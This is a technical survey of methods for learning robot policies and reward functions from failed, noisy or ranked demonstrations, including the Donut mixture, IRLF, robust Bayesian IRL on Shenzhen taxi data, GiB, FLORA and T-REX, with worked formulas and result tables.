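*Robot learning by observing humans activities and modeling failures* (Michieletto, Rizzi and Menegatti, 2013) tested the Donut mixture on failures with a different cause. Twelve actors had each thrown a ball correctly three times. The researchers mapped 34 of these throws onto one joint of a small humanoid robot, whose arm is very different from a person's, and only 11 reached a basket 40 centimetres away. From the 23 misses alone, the Donut mixture generated 15 new throws, of which 11 scored. The mean of an ordinary Gaussian mixture missed. When the Donut mixture learned from all 34 throws, only 4 of 15 new throws scored, compared with 13 of 15 when it learned from the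 11 successes alone. The mixture cannot use labels that mark which throws succeeded, so adding good throws to the bad ones did not help it. Each count comes from a single sequence of related throws, so the exact numbers could easily have come out differently.

### Why a second dimension is harder

With one joint, the robot always stays within positions that the human also visited, but with two it soon reaches positions that no human attempt covered, where the mixture's velocities are little more than guesses. Neighbouring Donuts can also interfere with each other, since the ring around one failure may fill the hole at another.

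The 2012 extension therefore searches over whole attempts instead of momentary velocities. In a simulated game of minigolf, for example, an attempt is a point with up to four coordinates: the ball's two position coordinates, the hitting speed and the angle. Grollman and Billard placed a single broad Gaussian over the human attempts and cut a hole at each failure. The resulting multidonut distribution is

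P(x) ∝ N(x | μ₀, Σ₀) × ∏ₖ [1 − exp(−½(x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ))].

Each factor in the product is zero at failure μₖ and approaches 1 far from it, and Σₖ sets the width of this hole. Because the factors multiply, a nearby failure can no longer fill the hole. To choose its next attempt, the robot draws points from the broad Gaussian until it accepts one, accepting each with a probability equal to the product.

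Six people gave failed demonstrations on two minigolf courses and on an abstract search task that used colours as feedback. All the variants did about equally well where many settings led to success. The table shows the average number of robot trials for a harder problem with one correct point. In the variant centred on the last attempt, the robot searches around the human's final failure and cuts no holes.

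| Person | Failures supplied | Centred on last attempt | Gaussian, no holes | Holes scaled by recency | Equal holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7 | 335 | 3,356 | 4,331 | 6,547 |
| G | 8 | 64,756 | 13,000 | 176,828 | 274,418 |
| D | 9 | 45 | 147 | 83 | 80 |
| M | 18 | 420 | 1,061 | 597 | 759 |
| J | 29 | 198 | 60 | 56 | 59 |
| K | 33 | 51 | 446 | 187 | 135 |

Searching near the last attempt was the best variant overall and the fastest for four of the six people. Cutting equal holes helped with the data from M, K and D. But it hurt performance for the two people who had supplied the fewest failures, and G's data then required 21 times as many trials.

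The last attempt is such a good starting point because it reflects everything the person learned from watching the earlier ones. The robot saw the settings people chose but not the results that led them to change those settings. A cluster of attempts might mean that the person felt close to success, or that they had exhausted the area and the robot should look elsewhere. Grollman and Billard concluded that the robot mainly lacked human feedback on its own trials, and suggested grades such as "better", "worse" and "no change". These grades would bring back an evaluator much like da Silva's.

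*Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, 2013) supplied the feedback in another way, in a ping-pong experiment where 13 volunteers made 266 attempts, 53 of them successful. It fitted a Gaussian to successful attempts and measured how bad each failure was by its distance from the centre, so the measure depended on having successes. This distance set the size of the failure's hole. Five human attempts were a better starting point than five random ones when the robot had to find both launch speed and timing, but not when it had to find timing alone. This supports the claim that human failures show where to search, and suggests that they help more when the search space is larger.

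The holes were also useful once the robot could play. Its motors drifted, so a setting that worked stopped working after about four repetitions. Rai and colleagues cut a hole at each new failure and sampled nearby, adjusting only the timing, and the robot succeeded in five to eight of ten tries.

### Rewards that point away from failure

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extended reward learning to failed demonstrations. Its method, IRLF, needs a set of successful demonstrations and a set of failed ones. Marking a learner driver's trips as successes or failures is far easier than writing a reward function for driving, and a non-expert with a simulator can produce failures on purpose. Earlier methods, such as Zheng, Liu and Ni's, reduced the influence of bad behaviour but did not learn from it.

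IRLF extends maximum-entropy IRL, in a version that handles uncertain outcomes by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. Write D for the successes and F for the failures. Let μ̃(D) and μ̃(F) be the average feature totals in the two sets, and let μ(π | D) and μ(π | F) be the totals that policy π would produce from the same starting states. Shiarlis and colleagues use some auxiliary variables to keep the computation manageable. Once those are eliminated, the problem is to maximise

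H(π) + ‖μ(π | F) − μ̃(F)‖² / 2λ, subject to μ(π | D) = μ̃(D).

H is the policy's entropy. The constraint is the usual feature matching, applied to the successes. The squared distance favours policies whose features differ from those of the failures, and a smaller λ gives this term more influence.

The learned reward is (w_D + w_F) · φ, with one set of weights for each kind of demonstration. In every round, the program computes the best policy for the current reward and then updates both sets:

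w_D ← w_D − α(μ(π | D) − μ̃(D))

w_F = (μ(π | F) − μ̃(F)) / λ

Here α is a small step size. If the policy shows more of a feature than the successes do, the feature's weight in w_D falls. The weights w_F instead widen any existing gap between the policy and the failures. If the failures average 0.8 collisions per run and the current policy averages 0.2, collisions get a weight of −0.3 in w_F with λ = 2 and −1.2 with λ = 0.5.

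The formula for w_F contains no information about which direction is bad. If an early policy averaged 0.9 collisions, more than the failures, the weight would be +0.05 and would reward collisions. The program therefore starts with a large λ, which gives the failures almost no influence, and lowers it each round until it reaches a floor. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this schedule prioritizes finding good weights for the successes before turning to the failures. The schedule also reduces oscillation, because w_D moves in small steps while w_F jumps straight to its solution.

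### When a failure is almost a success

Labeling a run as failed doesn't show whether it was wrong throughout or in only one respect. IRLF compares the features one at a time, so nobody has to mark when the run went wrong. Suppose a failed run reaches the target just as the successful ones do but hits somebody on the way. As the policy comes to match the successful runs at reaching the target, it also matches the failed one, so the gap between the policy and the failed run on that feature is close to zero and w_F has almost no effect on it. On collisions, the gap is large, and both sets of weights push the policy in the same direction.

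The features must record what distinguishes failures from successes. If they describe a robot's path but not whether it dropped the cup, a failed delivery looks the same as a successful one and contributes nothing. Accidental differences can also mislead the method. If all the failures happened to occur on the left side of a corridor, w_F would reward keeping to the right wherever the successes didn't determine which side to take.

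The constraint also limits how failures can affect the result. If the successful and failed demonstrations start from the same states and use the same features, matching the successes exactly also fixes the distance from the failures. The failures can then change how quickly the program reaches the final policy, but they cannot change the policy itself. They can do that only if they start from different states or have their own features, which the method allows.

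### Testing the method on good and bad goals

The main experiments took place on a simulated grid, where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward function for a successful demonstrator and another for a failing one, and generated demonstrations from both. They did this in three variations:

- **Contrasting:** the successful demonstrator reached the target and avoided the obstacle, while the failing one sought collisions.
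- **Overlapping:** the failing demonstrator sought both the target and collisions.
- **Complementary:** the successful demonstrator cared only about the target and the failing one only about collisions.

Over 20 runs of 60 rounds, with demonstrations from five starting states, IRLF scored higher than ordinary IRL on the successful demonstrator's reward in all three variations. In the overlapping case, it still headed for the target even though the failed demonstrations did too. In the contrasting case, it also scored higher when the successes came from 50, 200 or 2,000 starting states and the failures from five.

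In the complementary case, the IRLF policy did even less of what the failing demonstrator wanted than the successful demonstrator did. This could not happen if the policy exactly matched the successes from the same starting states. Either the programs had not reached an exact match after 60 rounds, or the match did not carry over to the new starting states used for testing. The experiments therefore don't show whether IRLF learns faster or reaches a better final answer.

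The reward learned by ordinary IRL was flat around the obstacle, because demonstrators who keep their distance provide little evidence that being there is bad. IRLF, which also used the failed demonstrations, assigned a low reward to the obstacle and its surroundings.

A second simulation involved a factory with 512 states and features for cleaning, painting and joining two parts. Both demonstrators valued having the first part clean and painted, but the failing one put a weight of −2 on joining the parts, while the successful one put +0.4 on it. After 30 rounds, IRLF came very close to the successful demonstrator's value, and ordinary IRL did less well.

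To test the method with real data, the researchers recorded 47 successful demonstrations in which an expert drove a telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another in a socially appropriate way. For safety, they produced the 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. Nobody knew the true reward, so they ran ordinary IRL on each set, treated the two learned rewards as the true ones and generated new demonstrations from them. IRLF also did better than ordinary IRL on these, over six runs. However, the generated demonstrations fit the method's assumptions far better than human ones do, and the researchers did not use the learned policy to drive a robot.

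In all of these tests, the failing demonstrators were skilled at pursuing a bad goal, whereas Grollman and Billard's demonstrators pursued the right goal but failed to reach it. This difference explains how the Donut method can search near failures while IRLF moves away from them. If the Donut method received recordings of deliberate collisions, it would search for success close to a collision. IRLF can handle failed attempts at the right goal, but only by comparing them with successes, and it doesn't use the fact that the person was trying to succeed. Knowing only that a demonstration failed is not enough to choose between the two approaches.

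### Later uses of failed attempts

*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extended IRLF from linear rewards to rewards computed by a deep neural network. Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021), in *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, combined both kinds of demonstration to teach a robot a skill directly, without a reward function. *TW-CRL* (2025) criticises IRLF for not fully analysing patterns of failure and adds information about time. The criticism is reasonable because IRLF sums features over a whole run, so a long competent approach can outweigh a brief mistake at the end. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) has since added 29,500 annotated robot trajectories to the data available for training and testing reward models.

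*Track-and-Complete* (2026) returns to the premise that a failed attempt reveals what the person wanted. It uses a single video of a human failing at a task and has a simulated humanoid imitate the motion until the motion stops being useful. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then infers the intended outcome and writes a reward for completing the task. The model infers the goal from general knowledge of what people usually try to do, and if that inference is wrong, the robot will learn to complete a different task. The Donut method had no representation of the goal and relied on an observer to recognise success.

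## Inferring the reliability of each action: Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014

Taxi records cover many trips but contain very little information about how well they were driven. Most drivers know the roads and take efficient routes, but a newcomer may be wrong about which roads are slow, and a dishonest driver who knows the roads may take a detour to raise the fare. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) tried to learn the cost of each road from such records without anyone marking the bad trips. They wanted the same calculation to identify those trips, which could help detect fraud.

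Zheng and colleagues complained that the few earlier methods for imperfect demonstrations relied on "external routines" to find out how good each demonstration was, citing da Silva and colleagues (2006) and Grollman and Billard (2011). Both methods did need outside information, so the description is broadly right, but its details fit neither method well. Da Silva's evaluator compared policies that the learner had computed, not demonstrations. Grollman and Billard's robot did learn what to avoid, as Zheng and colleagues wrote, but nobody had to tell it which failure was worse.

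Zheng and colleagues called their method superior because it needs no such help, but that is true only when most of the data is good. If every demonstration has failed, as in Grollman and Billard's experiments, a method that looks for outliers has no reliable majority to compare them with and will learn the failures as normal behaviour.

### One inverse temperature per action

Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann model uses one inverse temperature, β, for all the data. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a separate value, α, from 0 to 1, for each recorded action. An action counts as evidence about the reward in the usual way when its α is 1 and carries no information when its α is 0. Because α is not observed, the method infers it along with the reward. Zheng and colleagues compared this to a weighted regression in which the weights are initially unknown.

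The upper limit of 1 matters because the data determine only the product of reliability and reward, as in the first section's example. The method fixes the scale of the rewards by assuming most α values are close to 1.

The method needs a prior distribution that expresses this assumption while still allowing a few values near 0. Zheng and colleagues could not find a well-known distribution between 0 and 1 with the right shape, so they changed the variable to

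α = exp(−γ²),

where γ can be any real number. A γ of 0 gives an α of 1, and a large γ in either direction gives an α near 0. They could then choose a standard distribution for γ.

The next table shows, for several values of α, the probability that a demonstrator choosing between two actions in a state picks the one whose value is 3 lower. The last column is the pull of that choice on the reward estimate, meaning the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as the estimated gap of 3 shrinks.

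| α | Probability of the worse action | Pull towards a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 (impossible in this model) | 0.953 | −0.05 |

When α is 1, the choice has a probability of 1 in 21, and the learner can raise that probability by moving the two actions' values closer together. This is how a few bad actions distort an ordinary reward estimate. The effect disappears as α falls.

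The pull never becomes negative, because exp(−γ²) is always positive. The method can therefore ignore a bad action but can never treat it as evidence against that action. In the first section's example, some people wanted the opposite of everyone else and picked B over A 95% of the time. Their choices are very informative to anyone who knows that they are opposed. With an α of −1, each choice of B would be evidence that A is better, but this model can at most ignore those choices.

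The restriction is justified because, in a one-step problem like that one, reversing the sign of every reward and every α gives exactly the same probabilities. Without quality labels, a method that allowed negative values could therefore explain the same data by supposing that the majority consistently does what it least wants, and only the prior could rule this out. Shiarlis and colleagues could learn from bad behaviour because they had labels showing which demonstrations were bad.

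### Alternating between reliabilities and rewards

If the reward were known, it would be easy to see which actions were poor. If the reliabilities were known, estimating the reward would be a weighted version of Bayesian IRL. Since neither is known, Zheng and colleagues used expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two such problems:

1. Start with a guess at the reward function and compute the value of every action.
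2. For each recorded action, combine its probability under the current reward with the prior on γ, and work out the expected value of α.
3. Estimate the reward again, giving each action an influence that depends on its expected α.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

Step 2 has no exact solution when γ has the Laplace prior that Zheng and colleagues chose, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. They used the fact that a Laplace distribution is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians with different variances. Each action can then have a Gaussian prior on γ, whose variance the program adjusts to

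√E[γ²] / b,

where b sets how quickly the Laplace distribution falls away from zero. With b² at 1.5, the value in their experiments, an action whose γ is typically about 0.2 gets a variance of 0.16, while one whose γ is about 2 gets a variance of 1.63. An action that already looks suspect thus has more room to look worse, and one that looks sound stays close to an α of 1. The program estimates E[γ²] from random samples. It needed fewer than 80 samples on average, and the variance usually settled within ten rounds.

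For step 3, they replaced a sum with no closed form with a simpler bound, then used Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, which takes a random walk through possible reward functions and returns their average.

Expectation-maximisation can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. This would happen here if the first guess at the reward made some corrupted demonstrations look good. Step 2 would rate them as reliable and the demonstrations that disagreed as unreliable, and step 3 would fit a reward that supported those ratings. A large majority of reliable demonstrations makes this less likely, because it has more weight in the first re-estimate.

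### Why a long tail helps

The Laplace density is

L(γ) = (b / 2) exp(−b|γ|).

A Gaussian density falls with the square of γ, so it makes large values far less probable. To test whether this difference matters, Zheng and colleagues built a second version of their method with a Gaussian prior and matched the two densities at zero.

In terms of α, the Laplace prior is concentrated near both 0 and 1, so an action is probably either sound or worthless. The matched Gaussian is concentrated only near 1. The next table again uses b² = 1.5 and the bad actions from the earlier example, each 3 below the better of two actions.

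| | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that α is above 0.9 | 33% | 38% |
| Prior probability that α is below 0.1 | 16% | 2% |
| Prior probability that α is below 0.01 | 7% | 0.1% |
| Expected α before seeing any data | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Expected α after one bad action | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Expected α after ten bad actions that share one α | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With the Gaussian prior, a bad action retains over half of its full reliability, so it keeps distorting the reward. The distorted reward then makes the action look less bad in the next round. The Laplace prior lets the method stop relying on the action sooner.

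The table also shows that a single action is weak evidence about its own reliability. Lowering α from 1 to 0 raises the probability of the action in the example only from 0.047 to 0.5, a factor of about 10.5. Even under the Laplace prior, its expected α is still 0.31. If ten such actions share one α, the factor is 10.5 to the tenth power, which leaves little doubt that they are unreliable.

In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues used a single α for each trajectory because they wanted to classify whole trajectories as reliable or corrupted. This suits a driver who takes a fraudulent route from start to finish. It works less well for a competent driver who makes one wrong turn, because the wrong turn gets the same reliability as the rest of the trip. The experiments therefore test the prior and the alternating procedure, but not how well the method can find an isolated bad action. Beliaev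 and Pedarsani later modeled reliability even more coarsely, with one value for each person.

### Grid worlds

The first experiments used simulated grids of various sizes in which an agent tries to reach an exit at the lowest total cost. Zheng and colleagues drew the costs of the squares from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and generated demonstrations from the Boltzmann model. They gave a randomly chosen 10% of the trajectories an α averaging 0.1 and the rest an α averaging 0.9.

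They compared the Laplace version with the Gaussian version and with ordinary Bayesian IRL. They measured the squared error of the reward and how well it ranked the actions in each state. To measure how well each method distinguished good trajectories from corrupted ones, they used the ratio of the two groups' average reliabilities (good to corrupted) and the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good trajectory receives a higher reliability than a randomly chosen corrupted one. Ordinary Bayesian IRL has no reliabilities, so they used the average probability of a trajectory's actions instead. The Laplace version did best on all four measures, and the Gaussian version came second.

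This test favoured the method because the corrupted demonstrators had the same goal as the others and followed the same formula with a lower α, which is the kind of error the method can represent. They also weren't very bad. If two actions differ in value by 10, a demonstrator with an α of 0.1 still picks the better one 73% of the time. None of the simulated agents had a mistaken idea of the costs or took a detour on purpose, although these were the two problems Zheng and colleagues described in their introduction.

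### Shenzhen taxis

The second data set consisted of real taxi trajectories from a region of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Each segment was a state with an unknown cost, which was the same for every trip regardless of destination. Zheng and colleagues selected over 3,000 trajectories and held back 15% for testing.

They built the training set so that about 10% of it was anomalous. Some of these trajectories came from vacant taxis, whose drivers were looking for a fare and had no reason to take the most efficient route to wherever they ended up. The rest were obvious detours labelled by hand. The test set contained no vacant taxis.

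Nobody knows how drivers truly weigh each road, so the researchers measured how well each method predicted the test trips. For each trip, they calculated the negative logarithm of the average probability that the method gave to the driver's actions. The results for the Laplace version clustered around 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of about 96%. The other two methods did clearly worse. This gap is more informative than the high average, which is not surprising because much of a route offers only one sensible way to continue. The Laplace version also had the highest AUC for detecting vacant taxis in four training sets from four different days.

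The experiment can't support the paper's conclusion that sparse noise is quite common in real vehicle data, because Zheng and colleagues chose the proportion of anomalous trips themselves. It does show that the method can handle a real minority whose goal differs from the majority's, which the grid worlds did not test. Vacant taxis are probably an easy minority to detect, though, because drivers cruising for passengers wander on the way to their final position. Fraudulent drivers have to make their routes look plausible to passengers, and the paper gives no separate detection rate for detours.

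### Where people still supplied information

The learning procedure used no quality labels. The researchers needed them to build a training set in which 10% of the trajectories were vacant or detouring, and to calculate the AUC. This is a normal way to test a method that learns without labels.

The method has two settings, b and a second number that sets the weight of the prior relative to the data. Zheng and colleagues set b² to 1.5 and the second number to 0.5, which halves the weight of the prior, "after careful tuning" on the grid worlds. They reused both settings for the taxis. If they tuned the settings by how well the method found corrupted trajectories, they used labels that only a simulation provides automatically.

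They also varied b² from 0.5 to 4 on the taxi data. Detection was not very sensitive to b² but got worse at the higher values. This is because the probability that the prior assigns to an α below 0.1 drops from 34% to 5% over that range, which makes the method less likely to dismiss a trajectory. Someone with unlabelled data couldn't measure how detection changes with b², and would have to trust the published settings or guess how common bad demonstrations are.

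### One learned reliability for all the data

Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also objected to choosing the inverse temperature by hand, but they kept a single value for the whole data set. They gave it a broad gamma prior, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, and estimated it together with the reward. The model is called hierarchical because they also placed priors on the mean and spread of the reward prior and estimated those too.

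Estimating a single inverse temperature can help, even though only the priors separate it from the scale of the rewards. If the inverse temperature stays at 1 and the prior favours small rewards, the learner has to treat a perfect demonstrator as somewhat noisy, with weak preferences. Letting both priors adapt removes that constraint. When Choi and Kim used optimal demonstrators, their program estimated an inverse temperature far above 1 and recovered much better policies than Bayesian IRL with it fixed at 1.

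They also simulated demonstrators who chose at random among the actions within some distance of the best one. On a 24-by-24 grid, with 240 trajectories of 48 steps, the hierarchical method lost less value than fixed Bayesian IRL or maximum-entropy IRL at every distance they tried. When the demonstrators were poor enough, all three methods learned better policies than the demonstrators' own.

Short-sighted demonstrators were harder to learn from. The hierarchical method did about as well as maximum-entropy IRL, and no method outperformed the people it learned from. Choi and Kim pointed out that a constant level of reliability can't represent somebody who chooses well when the goal is near and at random when it is far away. A separate reliability for each action could, in principle. But if short-sightedness leads everybody to make the same mistake in the same place, their agreement makes the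 mistake look reliable, and nothing in the data would lead Zheng's method to lower the mistake's α.

A single inverse temperature cannot fix contamination either, because changing it cannot correct the ratio between two rewards. Choi and Kim's taxi experiment used 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,518 road segments, with no bad drivers added. The hierarchical method predicted turns and routes better than the alternatives, including fixed Bayesian IRL, but this shows only that it fits ordinary drivers well.

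Choi and Kim also constructed a chain of five states with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right, where the best policy is always to try to move right. They gave the learner the optimal action in every state and a prior centred on the true rewards. The single most probable reward function led to the right action in the leftmost state, but the average of all the plausible reward functions led to the wrong one, because the average included many reward functions that contradict the demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues took an average of this kind in step 3, so their method could make the same error even after finding every bad trajectory.

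### Keeping the good parts of a bad demonstration

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) judges each subtask of a demonstration separately. Suppose a robot is learning to make coffee from someone who fumbles the pod and then closes the lid perfectly. Judging the whole demonstration wastes the second part, while judging each movement separately leaves very little evidence for each judgment. Subtasks are a unit between the two. GiB prepares data for imitation learning, so it produces a policy and no reward function.

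GiB first trains a neural network to represent each moment of a demonstration as a short list of numbers. At the same time, it gives each demonstration a weight near 0 or 1. Demonstrations get a low weight if their actions, path or final state differ from those of the majority. A script then divides every demonstration into subtasks, for instance whenever the gripper opens. For each subtask, GiB fits a Gaussian distribution to the highly weighted demonstrations. It then measures how far every demonstration, including the highly weighted ones, deviates from that distribution, and removes a preset number of the most deviant subtasks.

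Sojib and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, mixing demonstrations from an expert with those of five people aged 31 to 61 who had no technical or gaming background. They also tested it on a real robot arm that put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and closed it. For safety, two of the researchers recorded the bad demonstrations on the real robot, imitating common mistakes. The table shows the success rates of policies trained on each selection of the data. BED, the first stage of GiB used alone, drops whole demonstrations. DemInf scores demonstrations with an estimate of mutual information, and LOF is a general method for finding outliers.

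| Training data | Simulation, average of four tasks | Real robot, full task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Only demonstrations known to be good | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Filtered by BED | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Filtered by DemInf | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Filtered by LOF | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Filtered by GiB | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In simulation, GiB has only a small advantage over dropping the bad demonstrations. On the real robot the advantage is large, and Sojib and colleagues attribute it to the usable segments that GiB recovers from the bad demonstrations. This is plausible with only 60 demonstrations, 20 of them bad, but it doesn't explain why BED, which recovers no segments, scored three times as high as training on the known-good data. Some of that difference may be chance, since each of the two scores of 0.15 comes from only 20 trials. The comparison between GiB and BED is easier to trust because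 each was tested in 40 trials, with 28 successes for GiB and 18 for BED.

Like Zheng's method, GiB assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and it treats rare actions as errors. In one coffee demonstration, the deviation score jumped when the robot nudged a tipped pod upright, a sensible recovery that few other demonstrations contained. The method can still handle good demonstrations that differ from one another. In a test with 20 demonstrations that lifted a pot by the left handle, 20 that used the right handle and 20 that were wrong, BED identified all 20 wrong ones.

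GiB also requires rough values for the number of good demonstrations to expect and the number of subtasks to remove. In a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, success was highest when GiB removed 40 subtasks and fell when it removed more or fewer. Choosing that number by training several policies and counting their successes would reintroduce quality labels after the filtering.

### A reward from five demonstrations

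*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLORA, a system for robots that learns a reward function from only five demonstrations. (*FLORA* (2026), a suite of models for labelling robot data, is separate.) Xu and Sun's system tracks the movements of the gripper and the objects in video. A large language model writes a short program that turns those movements into a measure of progress, and a numerical search adjusts the program's constants. The system favours programs that identify the stages of the task and whose measure of progress rises steadily during each demonstration.

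To test how much bad data the method could tolerate, Xu and colleagues added random errors to some of the five demonstrations of a simulated lever-pulling task. They then used the learned reward to rank successful, partly successful and random attempts, and compared this with the ranking from the simulator's own reward. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The last column shows how closely the learned reward followed elapsed time in successful attempts.

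| Noisy demonstrations out of five | Ranking, familiar positions | Ranking, new positions | Correlation with time, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The learned reward still worked when most of the demonstrations were noisy, an apparent exception to the 50% limit on unaided methods. The noisy demonstrators were all trying to pull the lever and erred at random, so their mistakes did not point to a different goal. The language model also had prior knowledge of what pulling a lever involves. Xu and colleagues say the optimisation filtered out the bad behaviour, although FLORA never assigns a reliability to any demonstration. The filtering may happen simply because two clean demonstrations rule out programs that would fit only the noisy ones.

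When all five demonstrations were noisy, the reward could barely rank attempts from new positions, yet it correlated perfectly with time. FLORA optimises partly for steady progress through the demonstrations, and a clumsy demonstration has a beginning and an end too. A user with no failed attempts to rank would have seen no sign of the problem in that correlation.

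## Rankings supplied by people and rankings made by adding noise: Brown and colleagues, 2019

Zheng's method and GiB both search a mixed data set for its good demonstrations, which helps little when every demonstration is mediocre, as may happen when beginners made them all. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* instead presents Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward function that would rank them in the same order. A learner that works out what makes the better demonstrations better may be able to do more of it than any demonstrator did.

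The label is a comparison, as it was for da Silva and colleagues, but here a person compares existing recordings. T-REX doesn't need known features or a record of the demonstrators' actions. Later the same year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) replaced the person with a program that produces the ranking by adding random actions to a copy of the demonstrator.

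### Fitting a reward to a ranking

In T-REX, a neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R(τ) is the total over a trajectory τ. If τ₂ ranks above τ₁, the probability of that ranking under the current reward is

P = exp(R(τ₂)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))].

This is the Boltzmann model with β at 1, applied to a choice between two whole trajectories. The loss for the pair is −ln P, which is the same as

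ln(1 + exp(−[R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)])).

Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over many pairs. This is ordinary classification, so it doesn't require solving a planning problem for every candidate reward, as maximum-entropy IRL does. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy only after the reward is learned.

Suppose a walking robot covers 2 metres in run A and 5 metres in run B, and a person ranks B higher. If the reward is zero everywhere, the predicted probability P of that ranking is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With a reward of 0.5 per metre, the runs' total rewards differ by 1.5, P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With a reward of 1 per metre, they differ by 3, P is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Training therefore raises the reward for distance. At 1 per metre, a 20-metre run has a predicted total of 20, four times that of run B, and the reinforcement learning algorithm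 will look for such a run even though nobody has demonstrated one. The loss depends only on differences between runs, so the best demonstration does not have to be good.

The same pair can also mislead the learner. If run A took 4 steps and run B took 10, a reward of 0.5 per step gives totals of 2 and 5, the same as a reward of 1 per metre. The two rewards therefore have equal losses, but a robot that maximises the step reward could march on the spot. A third recording that covers 7 metres in 8 long strides and ranks above both would distinguish the two rewards, because the step reward gives it a total of 4, which is below run B's 5. T-REX can only extrapolate correctly if the recordings vary enough to break up such accidental associations.

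Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that irrelevant features, mistaken preferences and partly hidden states all make it worse. Optimising the wrong reward then takes the policy outside the training data, to states where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that, for some data sets, every reward function that minimises the T-REX loss leaves the policy far from optimal.

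A ranking can still supply information that perfect demonstrations lack. Brown and colleagues give the example of three actions, one good, one mediocre and one terrible. An expert always takes the good one, so ordinary IRL may assign equally low rewards to the other two. If the good action later stops working, a robot with those rewards has no reason to prefer the mediocre action to the terrible one. A single comparison between the two would provide one. For linear rewards, they also calculated that seven random comparisons would eliminate 99% of the wrong weight vectors, if each comparison halves the number that remain. Comparisons among a dozen similar recordings are less efficient because they rule out many of the same vectors.

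### T-REX on robots and Atari games

The first tests used simulated robots that had to move forward as far as possible. The researchers saved a reinforcement learning agent at intervals while it trained on the true reward and recorded one run from each saved version. They gave T-REX only the worst runs, ranked by true reward. For a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, T-REX received nine runs, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5. It learned a policy that covered 46.9 by crawling as in the demonstrations, but faster. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199 with a better gait, which T-REX did not find. For the one-legged Hopper, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and T-REX's policy covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 possible with the true reward.

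Two imitation methods did worse than T-REX on both tasks. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which guesses the demonstrator's actions and then copies them, reached 7.7 with HalfCheetah and 3.5 with Hopper. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier cannot distinguish it from the demonstrator, reached 7.4 and 8.1. With the four-legged robot Ant, however, T-REX covered only 7.3, while the best of the 40 runs it trained on had covered 54.6. Its learned reward also correlated less well with the true reward on Ant.

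For each of eight Atari games, T-REX used 12 recordings of partly trained agents, which make 66 pairs. It cut most of the recordings into thousands of short excerpts and labelled each pair of excerpts by the ranking of the recordings they came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a low-ranked recording can contain a passage of good play, but having so many labelled pairs let a large network learn from very few recordings. The researchers masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't rely on them.

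Brown and colleagues also tested rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Six workers judged each pair of videos, and the majority answer became the label. The table compares policies trained on the true rankings with policies trained on the workers' rankings. Each score is the average over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, workers' ranking |
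|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, while BCO and GAIL did not beat it in any game. The Q*bert scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the learned reward predicted the true score of better games poorly and the policy succeeded by repeating a trick that makes an enemy jump off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games.

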